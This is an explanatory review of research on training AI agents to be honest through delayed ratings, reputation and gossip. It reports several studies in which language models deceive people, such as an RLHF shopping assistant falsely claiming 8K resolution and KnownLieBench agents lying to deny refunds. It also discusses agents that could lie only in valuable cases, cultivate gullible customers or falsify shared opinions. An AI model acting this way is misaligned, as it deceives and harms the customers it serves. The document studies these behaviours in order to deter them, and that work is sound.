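A developer can delay the rating of a model until the customer has seen the result, which is a middle option between an immediate rating and a lasting record. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If customers rate a shopping assistant before the television they ordered arrives, the assistant can earn a good rating by promising features that the television lacks.

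In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the evaluator's rating of the assistant until the outcome of the customer's decision has been simulated. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a separate step simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. This outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so an exaggerated description can't improve it.

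A strong language model stood in for the human evaluators during training. With ordinary RLHF, customers' satisfaction rose as training went on, while the actual value of their choices fell. In one example, the RLHF model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model with 200 people, who shopped for products with hidden features. Utility was −1 if the purchase failed to meet the person's requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase had a utility of up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

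| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked both assistants about equally at first, and a difference appeared only with the outcome. None of these figures measure lying directly. People may also have made better choices because the answers were clearer or more relevant, though examples like the 8K one suggest that truthfulness played a part.

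Hindsight simulation resembles the immediate penalty, but the punishment for a lie is the customer's disappointment instead of a lost trade. It solves the gearbox problem when the simulator can reveal the fault a week later. A fault that the simulated customer can't discover goes unpunished here too. The assistant has no track record, and later customers don't hear about its bad advice.

### Language models and customers who remember

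A limited search found no experiment that trains language models with partners who keep a persistent record of them. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language-model agents update reputations after each encounter, spread them through gossip, and cut ties with disreputable partners. The paper does not show what happens when losing partners lowers a model's training reward.

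In the nearest experiment, the customer remembers, but the training does not take that memory into account. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service agents are under pressure to deny people what they are owed. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The researchers count a false claim only if the agent answered correctly, which largely rules out ignorance.

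The simulated customer brings 14 cases in a row. It keeps its memory and a trust score between 0 and 1 from each case to the next. At a trust score of 0.5, catching the agent in a lie lowers the score by 0.325, while an uneventful honest conversation raises it by 0.025. A customer with less trust checks the company's policy more often.

A customer's initial trust made little difference to how often agents lied. Across 18 models, the average rate under business pressure stayed around 24–25% at low, medium and high trust. But among the 11 models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with a distrustful customer to 58% with a trusting one.

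The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B using two kinds of reward. One was based on the final outcome, such as whether the customer got the refund, and the other on a judge's label of whether the agent had lied. For each kind, they trained some versions to favour the customer and others to favour the company. The table covers the versions meant to make the agent more honest.

| Training | Lying before | Lying after |
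|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conversations where the customer got what was owed | 51% | 40% |
| Preference training on the same outcomes | 51% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations labelled free of lies | 47% | 45% |
| Preference training on the lie labels | 47% | 46% |
| Online reinforcement learning on outcomes | 51% | 49% |

Only the first change was large enough to rule out chance. None of the training that favoured the company clearly increased lying. The training was light, with only 50 steps of online reinforcement learning, so stronger training might still work. But the results show that a direct penalty won't necessarily produce anything like the 77.6% reduction in the house-selling study, which used a different measure and many more examples.

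Fine-tuning on the judge's labels unexpectedly made lies more successful in conversations without business pressure. The share that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%, whether the training favoured honesty or deception. The margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that counting lies alone could miss a change in how often they succeed.

None of these rewards included the customer's later trust. Adding it might not have made honesty the better strategy, because in this test trust mainly helps the agent's lies succeed. The customer can check more carefully but cannot go elsewhere. An agent rewarded for the company's results over all 14 cases could do well by being honest in unimportant cases and lying in valuable ones, as the hostile adviser does in Sobel's model of credibility. A fair test of reputation would need customers who could leave, so that an honest agent earned more by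 keeping them.

### An incentive to shape the future

Making later encounters count also gives a model a reason to influence them in ways unrelated to honesty. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using the example of a news recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The system can score higher by making better predictions, but also by changing people's interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

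One protection is to train the system only on the immediate result, so that it has no reason to make its future tasks easier. Reputation training deliberately removes that protection by lengthening what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. A car seller whose return includes next month's sales can increase that return by keeping customers satisfied, but also by cultivating customers who know nothing about gearboxes.

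Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would respond to such an incentive when their designers meant to hide it. An agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. The learning algorithm had a discount factor of zero, so it should have ignored the later benefit and defected every time.

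Ordinary learners defected, but many began to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This is different from training against a population of partners. A learner that cooperated in one round started the next with a higher reward, so it was more likely to be copied. Agents trained with a different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without this selection, because an agent that cooperates now has usually also cooperated in the previous round and is collecting the benefit.

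Krueger and colleagues considered this cooperation a failure because the designer wanted the agent to ignore the future, but in reputation training the designer wants something close to it. The experiment also suggests a risk when training is meant to ignore anything after the end of each sale. A developer who trains on single sales, but keeps whichever version of the model sold most over a month, may be selecting for long-term effects without intending to.

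The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing an article increases interest in its topic, so it shows that selection can amplify this kind of influence but doesn't establish that real recommenders have the same effect.

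One reply is that influencing the future is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning, which changes the future by preventing a crash. A seller that keeps customers by telling them the truth also influences the future in a way its designers want. But the seller gets the same reward whether customers return because it was honest or because it has found the ones who don't check what it tells them.

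Krueger and colleagues also propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the benefit of what it did to the previous copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary learners in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with a small population and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

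Swapping everything would defeat the purpose of reputation, because the seller would lose its record. A developer could instead keep the seller's record and change the buyers and the market around it. The seller could then affect its own future mainly through its record, and would gain little from cultivating particular customers. Krueger and colleagues did not test this version, and the seller would still have a reason to tamper with the record.

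The immediate penalty avoids more of the problem. The seller is penalized for the expected loss at once, and its reward doesn't depend on what later customers do, so training gives it no direct reason to influence them. But the developer has to recognize lies and estimate the losses they would cause, which a market of later buyers would otherwise do.

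## Judging strangers by their record

A buyer who remembers being cheated can withhold only its own business. Most buyers in a large market have never dealt with a given seller, so the seller's conduct affects their choices only if they know how it treated others. Treating a partner according to how it treated others is called indirect reciprocity, and biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people help strangers who will never be able to repay them.

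Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up some points so that a recipient gains more. If the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5, helping leaves the pair 4 points better off, but the donor does better by refusing. In a two-sided version, both agents decide at once whether to help. Each gains 4 points if both help and nothing if both refuse. If only one helps, it loses 1 point and the other gains 5, so this version is a prisoner's dilemma.

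A public record can make helping worthwhile. Suppose agents meet a new partner each time, refuse anyone they know to have refused its last partner, and help everyone else. An agent that refuses now saves the cost, c. Its next partner knows about the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds the benefit, b. Helping therefore pays if q × b is greater than c, or

q > c/b.

The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived this condition in 1998 from a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, partners must know each other's records more than 20% of the time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same condition for agents that use Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future reward each action brings. The difference is that q is multiplied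 by the discount factor, the weight an agent gives the next encounter relative to this one. If that weight is one half, an agent facing the same cost and benefit will help only if partners know its record more than 40% of the time.

Losing one benefit is enough to deter a refusal here because refusing saves so little. The car seller in earlier sections gains 7 from a lie and earns only 3 from an honest sale, so losing one sale would not deter it even if every buyer knew about the lie. Buyers would have to shun it for at least three sales to deter it.

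### Punishing a cheat without losing standing

The condition assumes that agents refuse partners with bad records. Whether they have a reason to do so depends on the assessment rule, also called a social norm, which determines how an observed act changes the actor's reputation. The simplest rule, image scoring, rates help as good and refusal as bad, whoever the recipient is.

Suppose agent A refuses to help agent B because B refused its last partner. Under image scoring, A now has a bad reputation too, so agent C refuses A and gets a bad reputation in turn. A saved 1 by refusing B but stands to lose 5 in its next encounter, so it would have done better to help. If every agent works this out, no agent punishes cheats and a good reputation brings no benefit. Geng and colleagues' result for image scoring avoids this problem because their agents always refused bad partners and had to learn only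 whether to help good ones.

The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) sorts assessment rules by how much information they use. First-order rules, such as image scoring, use only the donor's act. Second-order rules also use the recipient's reputation, and third-order rules add the donor's reputation. The table shows how four well-known rules rate a donor.

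| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, a donor loses its good reputation only if it refuses to help a recipient with a good reputation. Stern judging also penalizes donors for helping recipients with a bad reputation. Under both rules, a donor can refuse such a recipient and keep both its resources and its good reputation. Shunning is harsher, since a donor that meets a recipient with a bad reputation loses its own good reputation whether it helps or refuses.

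Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for third-order rules that keep cooperation stable and found eight especially successful ones, now known as the "leading eight". All eight rate helping a good recipient as good and refusing to help one as bad, and all let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its good rating. They differ in how they rate a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps one, and a bad donor that refuses one. Each of these three cases has two possible ratings, which gives eight combinations. The eight include simple standing and stern judging.

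### Mistakes and private opinions

An agent may mean to help and fail, or an observer may record the wrong rating. Stern judging works well despite such mistakes if everybody shares one record. An agent with an undeserved bad rating loses some help, but the partners that refuse it stay in good standing, and it recovers the next time it acts as the rule requires. If each kind of mistake happens 1% of the time, about 98% of agents are in good standing at any moment.

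Classic models often assume that a central monitor keeps this shared record, as *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out. Without a monitor, each observer has its own opinions, and a single mistake can spread. Suppose observer X thinks a recipient is bad and observer Y thinks it is good. Under stern judging, X rates a donor good for refusing this recipient and bad for helping it, while Y does the reverse, so X and Y end up disagreeing about the donor as well.

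Let D be the share of agents about whom X and Y disagree, and let e be the chance that exactly one of them misjudges an act. If both watch every encounter, their disagreement after the next round of ratings is

new D = D(1 − e) + (1 − D)e.

The share of agents that X and Y disagree about always settles at one half, however small e is. With a 1% error rate for each observer, e is about 2%. Starting from full agreement, X and Y disagree about 17% of agents after ten rounds and 43% after fifty. Eventually, X's opinion of an agent gives no indication of Y's, and an agent can't protect its reputation because about half of its observers will judge any act to be bad.

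Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores the recipient. X and Y disagree only when one of them misjudged an agent's latest act, which is about 2% of the time. Simple standing falls in between. Both observers approve of any help, so a disagreement about the recipient can lead to one about the agent only when the agent refuses to help. A rule that excuses justified refusals therefore works only if observers broadly agree about who deserves to be refused. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues found that noisy, private information can undermine cooperation under the leading eight.

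### Whether learners find cooperation

An assessment rule can make cooperation stable without leading agents to cooperate in the first place. If every agent ignores reputations and refuses to help, an agent that starts helping lowers its own payoff and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is also stable, even under stern judging. In evolutionary models, agents can escape this state by copying others that do well, but reinforcement learners usually learn only from their own experience.

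Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learning agents in the two-sided game under a fixed stern-judging rule. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. When the benefit was five times the cost, the agents cooperated barely more than under a rule that rated everybody bad, whereas evolutionary models predict 70–75% cooperation in similar conditions. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%.

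The agents' discount factor was 0.99, far above the 0.2 that Geng and colleagues' condition requires, so impatience was not the problem. Anastassacos and colleagues blame the stability of universal refusal and the erratic behaviour of partners early in training. The agents' limited information may also have contributed. As the paper describes it, each agent's estimates depended on its partner's reputation but not on its own, which makes it hard for an agent to learn that refusing has damaged its own reputation. Geng and colleagues' agents took both reputations into account, and some groups that started out refusing everybody learned to cooperate under each of the leading eight.

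Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that reputation is hard to learn from because its effects are indirect. An act towards one partner changes what that partner reports, which changes how other agents behave later. The learner receives only a somewhat different reward, long after the act. To test this, they placed a single learner among fixed agents that followed either the simple standing or the stern judging norm. Four existing methods, including LR2, ended up treating every partner alike in all the settings where the learner needed to discriminate.

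Their own method has the learner model the other agents from public observations, then use those models to calculate how a change in its behaviour would eventually affect its reward. This learner reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. However, it had joined a population that already rewarded good conduct, so the result does not show that a group of such learners could establish a rule from scratch.

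Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of their learning agents with fixed agents that help good partners and refuse bad ones. Two fixed agents in ten were enough for the rest to reliably learn the same strategy. The researchers also tried an introspective reward, which mixes an agent's payoff with the payoff it would get by playing against itself. An agent that refuses everybody does badly against a copy of itself, so this reward favours cooperation.

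Introspection alone raised cooperation to no more than 75%. The labels "good" and "bad" have no built-in meaning for a learner, so some agents learned to help partners labelled "bad" instead of those labelled "good". Fixed agents give the labels a consistent meaning. When the researchers combined them with introspection, cooperation reached at least 90% with just 5% of the population fixed.

Learning the assessment rule as well was much harder. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent rated both partners but received no reward for rating them well. Without help, the learners soon refused to cooperate with anyone, so there were no differences in behavior for reputations to reflect. When half the population was fixed and did not learn, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%, but adding introspection raised it to 80%.

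In about 75% of cases, these learners settled on image scoring, even though it penalizes justified refusals. The penalty may have done little harm because half the population was fixed and most of the others cooperated, so agents seldom met a partner with a bad reputation. Image scoring is also easier for separate agents to agree on, since they only need to see what the donor did.

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) tested the same aids on agents that did not know whether cooperation was worthwhile. Two agents each had four coins and could put them into a shared pot, which the game multiplied by a factor and split equally. The agents saw only a noisy reading of this factor. With a factor of 1.5, each agent gets 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 3. With a factor of 0.5, contributing makes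 the pair worse off.

Uncertainty reduced cooperation even when contributing was in each agent's own interest. A fixed rule based on stern judging and an introspective reward each raised it again. But the rule assigned reputations using the true factor, while the agents acted on their noisy readings. An agent that read a factor of 1.5 as 0.9 would sensibly keep its coins, but it would get a bad reputation for doing so if its partner had a good one.

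### Cooperation that leaves a group out

A rule can also sustain cooperation without benefiting everyone. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided otherwise identical agents into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. The assessment rule could treat encounters within a group differently from encounters between groups, which gave 256 possible rules. Smit and Santos measured cooperation as the chance that a random donor helps, and fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

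Under some biased rules, one stable outcome was that the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. About 81% of random encounters are between two majority agents, so the average cooperation rate would be around 80%, yet the minority would receive no help. A developer who looked only at that average could easily think the rule was working.

If the majority refused to help anybody, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas the majority could cooperate without the minority. A rough calculation using Smit and Santos's cost of 1 and benefit of 5 suggests why. About one partner in ten belongs to the minority, so a good reputation that matters only within that group brings an expected benefit of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of helping. For a majority agent, the corresponding figure is 4.5.

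Some biased rules sustained high levels of both cooperation and fairness because the agents themselves ignored group labels. All the rules that did best on both measures used either simple standing or stern judging within groups, and one of the two between groups.

Smit and Santos then simulated 50 Q-learning agents, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, with the benefit of cooperation set at ten times its cost. Several rules that should have sustained fair cooperation no longer did so reliably, but stern judging and its close variants worked almost as well as before. When the benefit was lower, success depended on how many agents started with a cooperative strategy.

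These agents did much better under stern judging than those of Anastassacos and colleagues, perhaps because of how their learning algorithm assigned credit. Whenever an agent received help, the algorithm credited the benefit to that agent's most recent act as a donor, which directly connected its conduct with a likely later reward. The games also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this was the reason.

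On a marketplace for AI agents, the group label could be the company that built the agent. Smit and Santos cite a field experiment on Airbnb in which hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. A record of past conduct does not prevent such discrimination if users also respond to the label, or if the rule for judging conduct is stricter for some groups.

### Agents that learn how to judge

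*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces LR2, a method that scales an agent's reward by its neighbours' opinion of it. The agents also learn how to form those opinions. In the main experiments, 400 agents on a grid played social dilemmas with their four neighbours, each using one neural network to choose whether to cooperate and another to rate its neighbours.

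The reward for the rating network compares what an agent earns from one neighbour with what it earns from its neighbours on average. (The printed formula adds these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably treats each neighbour separately.) The network also loses reward when its ratings differ from those of other agents that know the same neighbour. A small penalty for disagreement worked best. When the penalty counted as much as the rewards, cooperation suffered in the hardest setting.

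In a mild prisoner's dilemma, agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated. Those that could also see reputations cooperated 95% of the time, and LR2 agents always did. In a harsher version, only the LR2 agents cooperated, 98% of the time. Seeing reputations therefore helped in the mild version, but in the harsher one reputation helped only when it also changed the reward.

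Another test compared LR2 with fixed assessment rules. An agent received 1 if it and its partner both cooperated, 0 if both refused, and -0.33 if it cooperated but its partner refused. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator increased.

| Rule | Payoff 1.30 | Payoff 1.33 | Payoff 1.35 | Payoff 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
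| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules. Image scoring comes within five percentage points of LR2 in all four settings, and simple standing beats LR2 at the two highest payoffs. Stern judging, which worked so well for Smit and Santos, produced no cooperation. LR2 did reach 92–98% in the same four settings when reputation controlled half of an agent's reward instead of 40%, so its results depend heavily on how the developer sets that weight.

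LR2 also needs nearly all agents to take part. When 10% of agents ignored the reputation part of the reward, cooperation at the lowest payoff in the table fell from 82% to 35%. When 30% ignored it, cooperation disappeared. This would be a serious weakness in a marketplace, where each company trains its own agents and has little reason to reduce their reward for profitable sales.

Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, avoids the extra reward. The networks that form an agent's opinions learn only from payoffs in the game, changing in whatever way helps the agent choose more profitable actions. COOPER can also nudge agents towards their neighbours' opinions, but the researchers switched this off when all the agents were learning together, so the shared standards that emerged in those tests did not depend on it.

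They also identify a flaw in LR2, which uses an agent's reputation to scale its losses as well as its gains. An agent with a better reputation therefore registers more of the loss when it helps a partner and gets nothing back, which can discourage the agents most inclined to help.

When helping gave the recipient 0.5 and took 0.3 from the helper, ten COOPER agents on a network where a few agents had many connections cooperated 73% of the time, more than agents trained with LR2 or ordinary PPO. PPO agents without the reputation modules ended up refusing to help each other even when helping took only 0.1 from the helper. COOPER brought only a moderate improvement in the coin game, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2.

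Cooperation fell to 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, possibly because opinions took longer to spread. Among ten agents, it also fell from 73% to 38% when all the agents began with a perfect reputation instead of a neutral one.

The agents learned a surprising reputation rule. In the paper's worked example, an agent's score falls by about 1 when its partner helps it and rises by about 1 when its partner refuses. Agents help partners with a neutral or high score and refuse those with a very low one. Two agents that start at zero therefore alternate between helping and refusing each other, starting with help. Each earns 0.2 every other round, an average of 0.1 per round.

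Song and colleagues describe this pattern as an equilibrium, but they check only what happens when an agent refuses once and then returns to the pattern. Under their simplified rule, an agent's score depends on how its partner has treated it, not on what the agent itself has done, so the partner will help every other round regardless. An agent that always refused would earn 0.5 every other round, an average of 0.25, and would never be punished. The trained networks also use gossip and the agent's own reputation, so they may be harder to exploit.

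The COOPER agent behaved more like a reputation seeker when it joined agents with fixed strategies. Among agents that refused to help anyone without a high reputation, it learned to keep helping until they helped in return. In a mixed group, it helped unconditional cooperators slightly less often than it helped agents that responded to reputation.

*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reputation to control how much an agent experiments. An agent with a worse reputation than its neighbours tries random actions more often, which gives it more chances to discover that cooperation can repair its record. An agent with a better reputation experiments less, so it is less likely to damage its standing by accident. Agents cooperated more under this rule than with a fixed rate of experimentation. However, reputation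 was also part of the reward in this model, so agents could benefit from a good reputation apart from any help it brought them.

### From cooperation to honesty

In a donation game, an agent can only help or refuse, and neither act is a statement that could be false. The cooperation rates in these experiments therefore do not measure honesty. An agent that learned to cooperate because of its reputation would not necessarily have learned to tell the truth. A car seller, for example, could give generous discounts and still hide a faulty gearbox.

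The experiments come closest to lying when agents report on one another. In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the opinions they shared, and cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. This measures the damage done by false reports, but not how often agents made them or whether anything would deter them. In Lin and colleagues' game, each recipient sends a number about the donor, and the learner adjusts these numbers to its own advantage. The numbers have no agreed meaning, so there is no standard by which to call one false. (Language models can pass on reputations in words, which do have agreed meanings.)

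An assessment rule for honesty could be simpler than stern judging in one respect, because observers would not need to agree about who deserved to be lied to. Image scoring works poorly in the donation game because refusing help is both the offence and the punishment. In a market, the offence is lying and the punishment is taking business elsewhere. A buyer can punish a liar without lying, so the rule can rate every lie as bad, whoever the listener is, and leave refusals to trade out of the record.

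Getting the information is the harder problem. In the donation game, an observer sees at once whether the donor helped, but a seller's false claim about a gearbox may go unnoticed for a week. The record must therefore link the claim to the seller, and it can't be completed until someone checks the claim.

The delay alone can make lying profitable. Suppose buyers eventually discover every lie and then stop dealing with the car seller, whose discount factor is 0.9. If they find out immediately, a lie gains the seller 7 but loses it later trade worth 27. If they find out only after three more sales, the seller can lie in all four. Its gain is worth about 24.1, and the later trade it loses is worth about 19.7. A market could reduce this risk by limiting how many sales a seller can make before buyers have checked its earlier claims.

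A later check shows whether a claim was true, but deception also depends on what the seller had reason to believe.

| Later check | Seller had good reason to believe the claim | Seller had reason to think the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was true | Honest claim | Deception that the check misses |
| Claim was false | Honest mistake | Deception |

If the rule punishes every false claim, it treats honest mistakes as lies, much as Orzan and colleagues' rule could give a bad reputation to an agent that misread the factor. Like other false accusations, punishments for honest mistakes can make lying more rewarding than honesty if they happen often enough.

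Telling lies from mistakes requires evidence of what the seller knew, such as an inspection report or a log of the data it had read. In a test, researchers can first ask the agent a neutral question to find out what it knows, as KnownLieBench does. A record of many claims may also help. If honest errors are equally likely to favour the seller or the buyer, the chance that ten errors all favour the seller is about 1 in 1,000.

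But that test would be unfair to a seller that doesn't know about its cars' faults, because nearly all its mistakes would make the cars sound better than they are. Excusing every such mistake would give sellers a reason not to inspect their cars, so the rule would also have to penalize confident claims made without any basis. A seller that hasn't inspected the gearbox could protect its record by saying so.

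## Gossip between language-model agents

Gossip is a report about someone absent from the conversation, and it lets agents learn about strangers without a central record. A platform's score gives every reader the same number, calculated in the same way, but gossip can also explain what happened. A listener who hears "The seller told me the gearbox was sound, and it failed within a week" learns which claims to distrust. A listener who hears "The seller refused to sell to me because I cheated the last seller" can excuse a refusal that a score alone might count against the seller.

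Gossip can also be false, because the reporter might be mistaken or might want to damage a competitor. A market that uses gossip to deter lying must therefore cope with lies in the gossip.

### A public log of praise and blame

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests gossip in a system called ALIGN. In its main experiment, nine language-model agents play the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so they can't directly repay a favour or retaliate.

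After each encounter, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor. Every message goes into a log that all the agents can read. Before acting, a donor reads this log along with its own past experiences and reflections. The language model decides how much to believe each message, because no formula turns the messages into a score.

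The researchers' prompts described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, and included a discount factor, usually 0.99. The researchers did not tell agents to cooperate or protect their reputations, but they did mention that the recipient would publish a permanent message about the donor's choice, which is a fairly strong hint. In the main runs, they also explained how to check whether a player could gain by departing from a strategy. They did not train any model's weights, so all the behaviour came from prompts.

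### Why a selfish agent might help

The researchers give an equilibrium argument, meaning that they look for a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Suppose donors help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, and recipients report truthfully. A donor that helps pays the cost c now, receives the benefit b as a recipient next time, pays again, and so on. With a discount factor of γ, this stream is worth

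−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets nothing now or later. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if the discount factor γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. At γ = 0.5, a good reputation gains the donor 2 points, even after subtracting the points given up in the first act of help. At γ = 0.1, helping loses half a point overall.

Under the argument, recipients have much less reason to be honest. A recipient's later income depends on what others report about it, not on its own reports. It neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, so even a small benefit from harming a rival would make lying worthwhile. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, as it was under the assessment rules for judging strangers.

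The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring: a donor that refuses to help a known cheat loses its good reputation. The proof does not cover this case. A written message could explain that the refusal was justified, but in this game the cheat writes the message about the donor, so other agents would have to find the justification in older messages.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

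The researchers tested eight models, counting DeepSeek-V3.1 twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how often donors helped. The prompt described a game with no fixed end in every column except the third.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
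| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

In theory, cooperation is possible only under the conditions in the second column. DeepSeek's reasoning version fits this prediction exactly, and o4-mini nearly does. GPT-4o mini kept helping when it had nothing to gain, so its high rate of cooperation is little evidence of the effect of incentives. Every game stopped after 36 encounters, so the models that switched from helping to refusing were responding to what the prompt said about the ending.

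Each agent averaged 2 points per encounter if all agents cooperated and 0 if none did. In the two-sided version of the game, with gossip, DeepSeek's reasoning version again cooperated every time, but Gemini cooperated 23% of the time and Llama 17%. Results also varied between runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen over the five runs of the donation game.

In a third game, one agent chose how much to invest, and that sum tripled before the recipient decided how much to return. DeepSeek's reasoning version invested none of its resources without gossip and 70% with it, while Kimi invested nothing in either case.

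The fourth game was a market with six sellers and six buyers. Producing high quality always cost the seller 1 more than producing low quality. Buyers could order a cheap standard product or an expensive customized one, which was worth buying only if the quality was high. Without reviews, a selfish seller should produce low quality and a sensible buyer should order the standard product, and each earns 1. If the seller produces high quality and the buyer trusts the seller enough to order the customized product, the seller earns 2 and the buyer earns 3.

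With DeepSeek's reasoning version, reviews raised high-quality production from 11% to 99% and customized orders from 8% to 95%. Sellers' average earnings rose from 1.06 to 1.91, and buyers' rose to 2.93. Kimi's sellers also produced high quality 99% of the time, up from 26%, but its buyers ordered the customized product only 38% of the time, and the sellers' earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76. Producing high quality raised sellers' earnings only when buyers acted on the reviews. Sellers made no claims about their products, so this game measures product quality, not truthfulness.

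### How much the words add

The researchers also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the prompt did not explain what the digits meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20% and Llama's from 94% to 10%. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and both versions of DeepSeek cooperated at least 99% of the time. The other four did worse than with full messages, although the differences for Qwen and Gemini are small compared with variation between runs.

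For the stronger models, the main benefit of words was that every agent already knew what praise and criticism meant. The donation game has only two possible acts, so there is little to explain. The reasons for praise or criticism might matter more in a car market, where a buyer needs to know whether the seller lied about the gearbox or merely delivered the car late.

Gossip also adds less when agents can learn from their own experience. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* introduces RepuNet, in which each agent keeps a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for itself and each partner. After an encounter, an agent decides whether to stay connected to its partner and whether to gossip about it to a chosen listener. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account the source's reputation and how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable.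 It then updates its opinion of the agent being discussed and may disconnect from that agent.

The researchers ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents were asked to join an energy-saving scheme. In the third, one agent promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could later break the promise. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

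| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip caused a drop of only two to four percentage points, little more than the variation between runs. These agents could meet the same partners again and choose whom to keep, whereas ALIGN's agents met only strangers. Prompts produced all the behaviour here too, and in the prisoner's dilemma they described half the agents as altruistic. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Such mostly positive gossip may keep a group friendly, but it could leave a buyer with few warnings about dishonest sellers.

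### Opinions that spread by averaging

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained small networks with deep Q-learning rather than language models. Each agent forms opinions of others from what it sees, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then replaces each opinion with the average of its own and those of agents within a set distance. The communication network changes as agents move or join new groups.

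In one experiment, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that changed every round. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without them learned to defect. How far opinions spread made little difference, perhaps because agents soon met most of the others. Every version of this game with reputations also had gossip, so the experiment can't show what gossip contributed.

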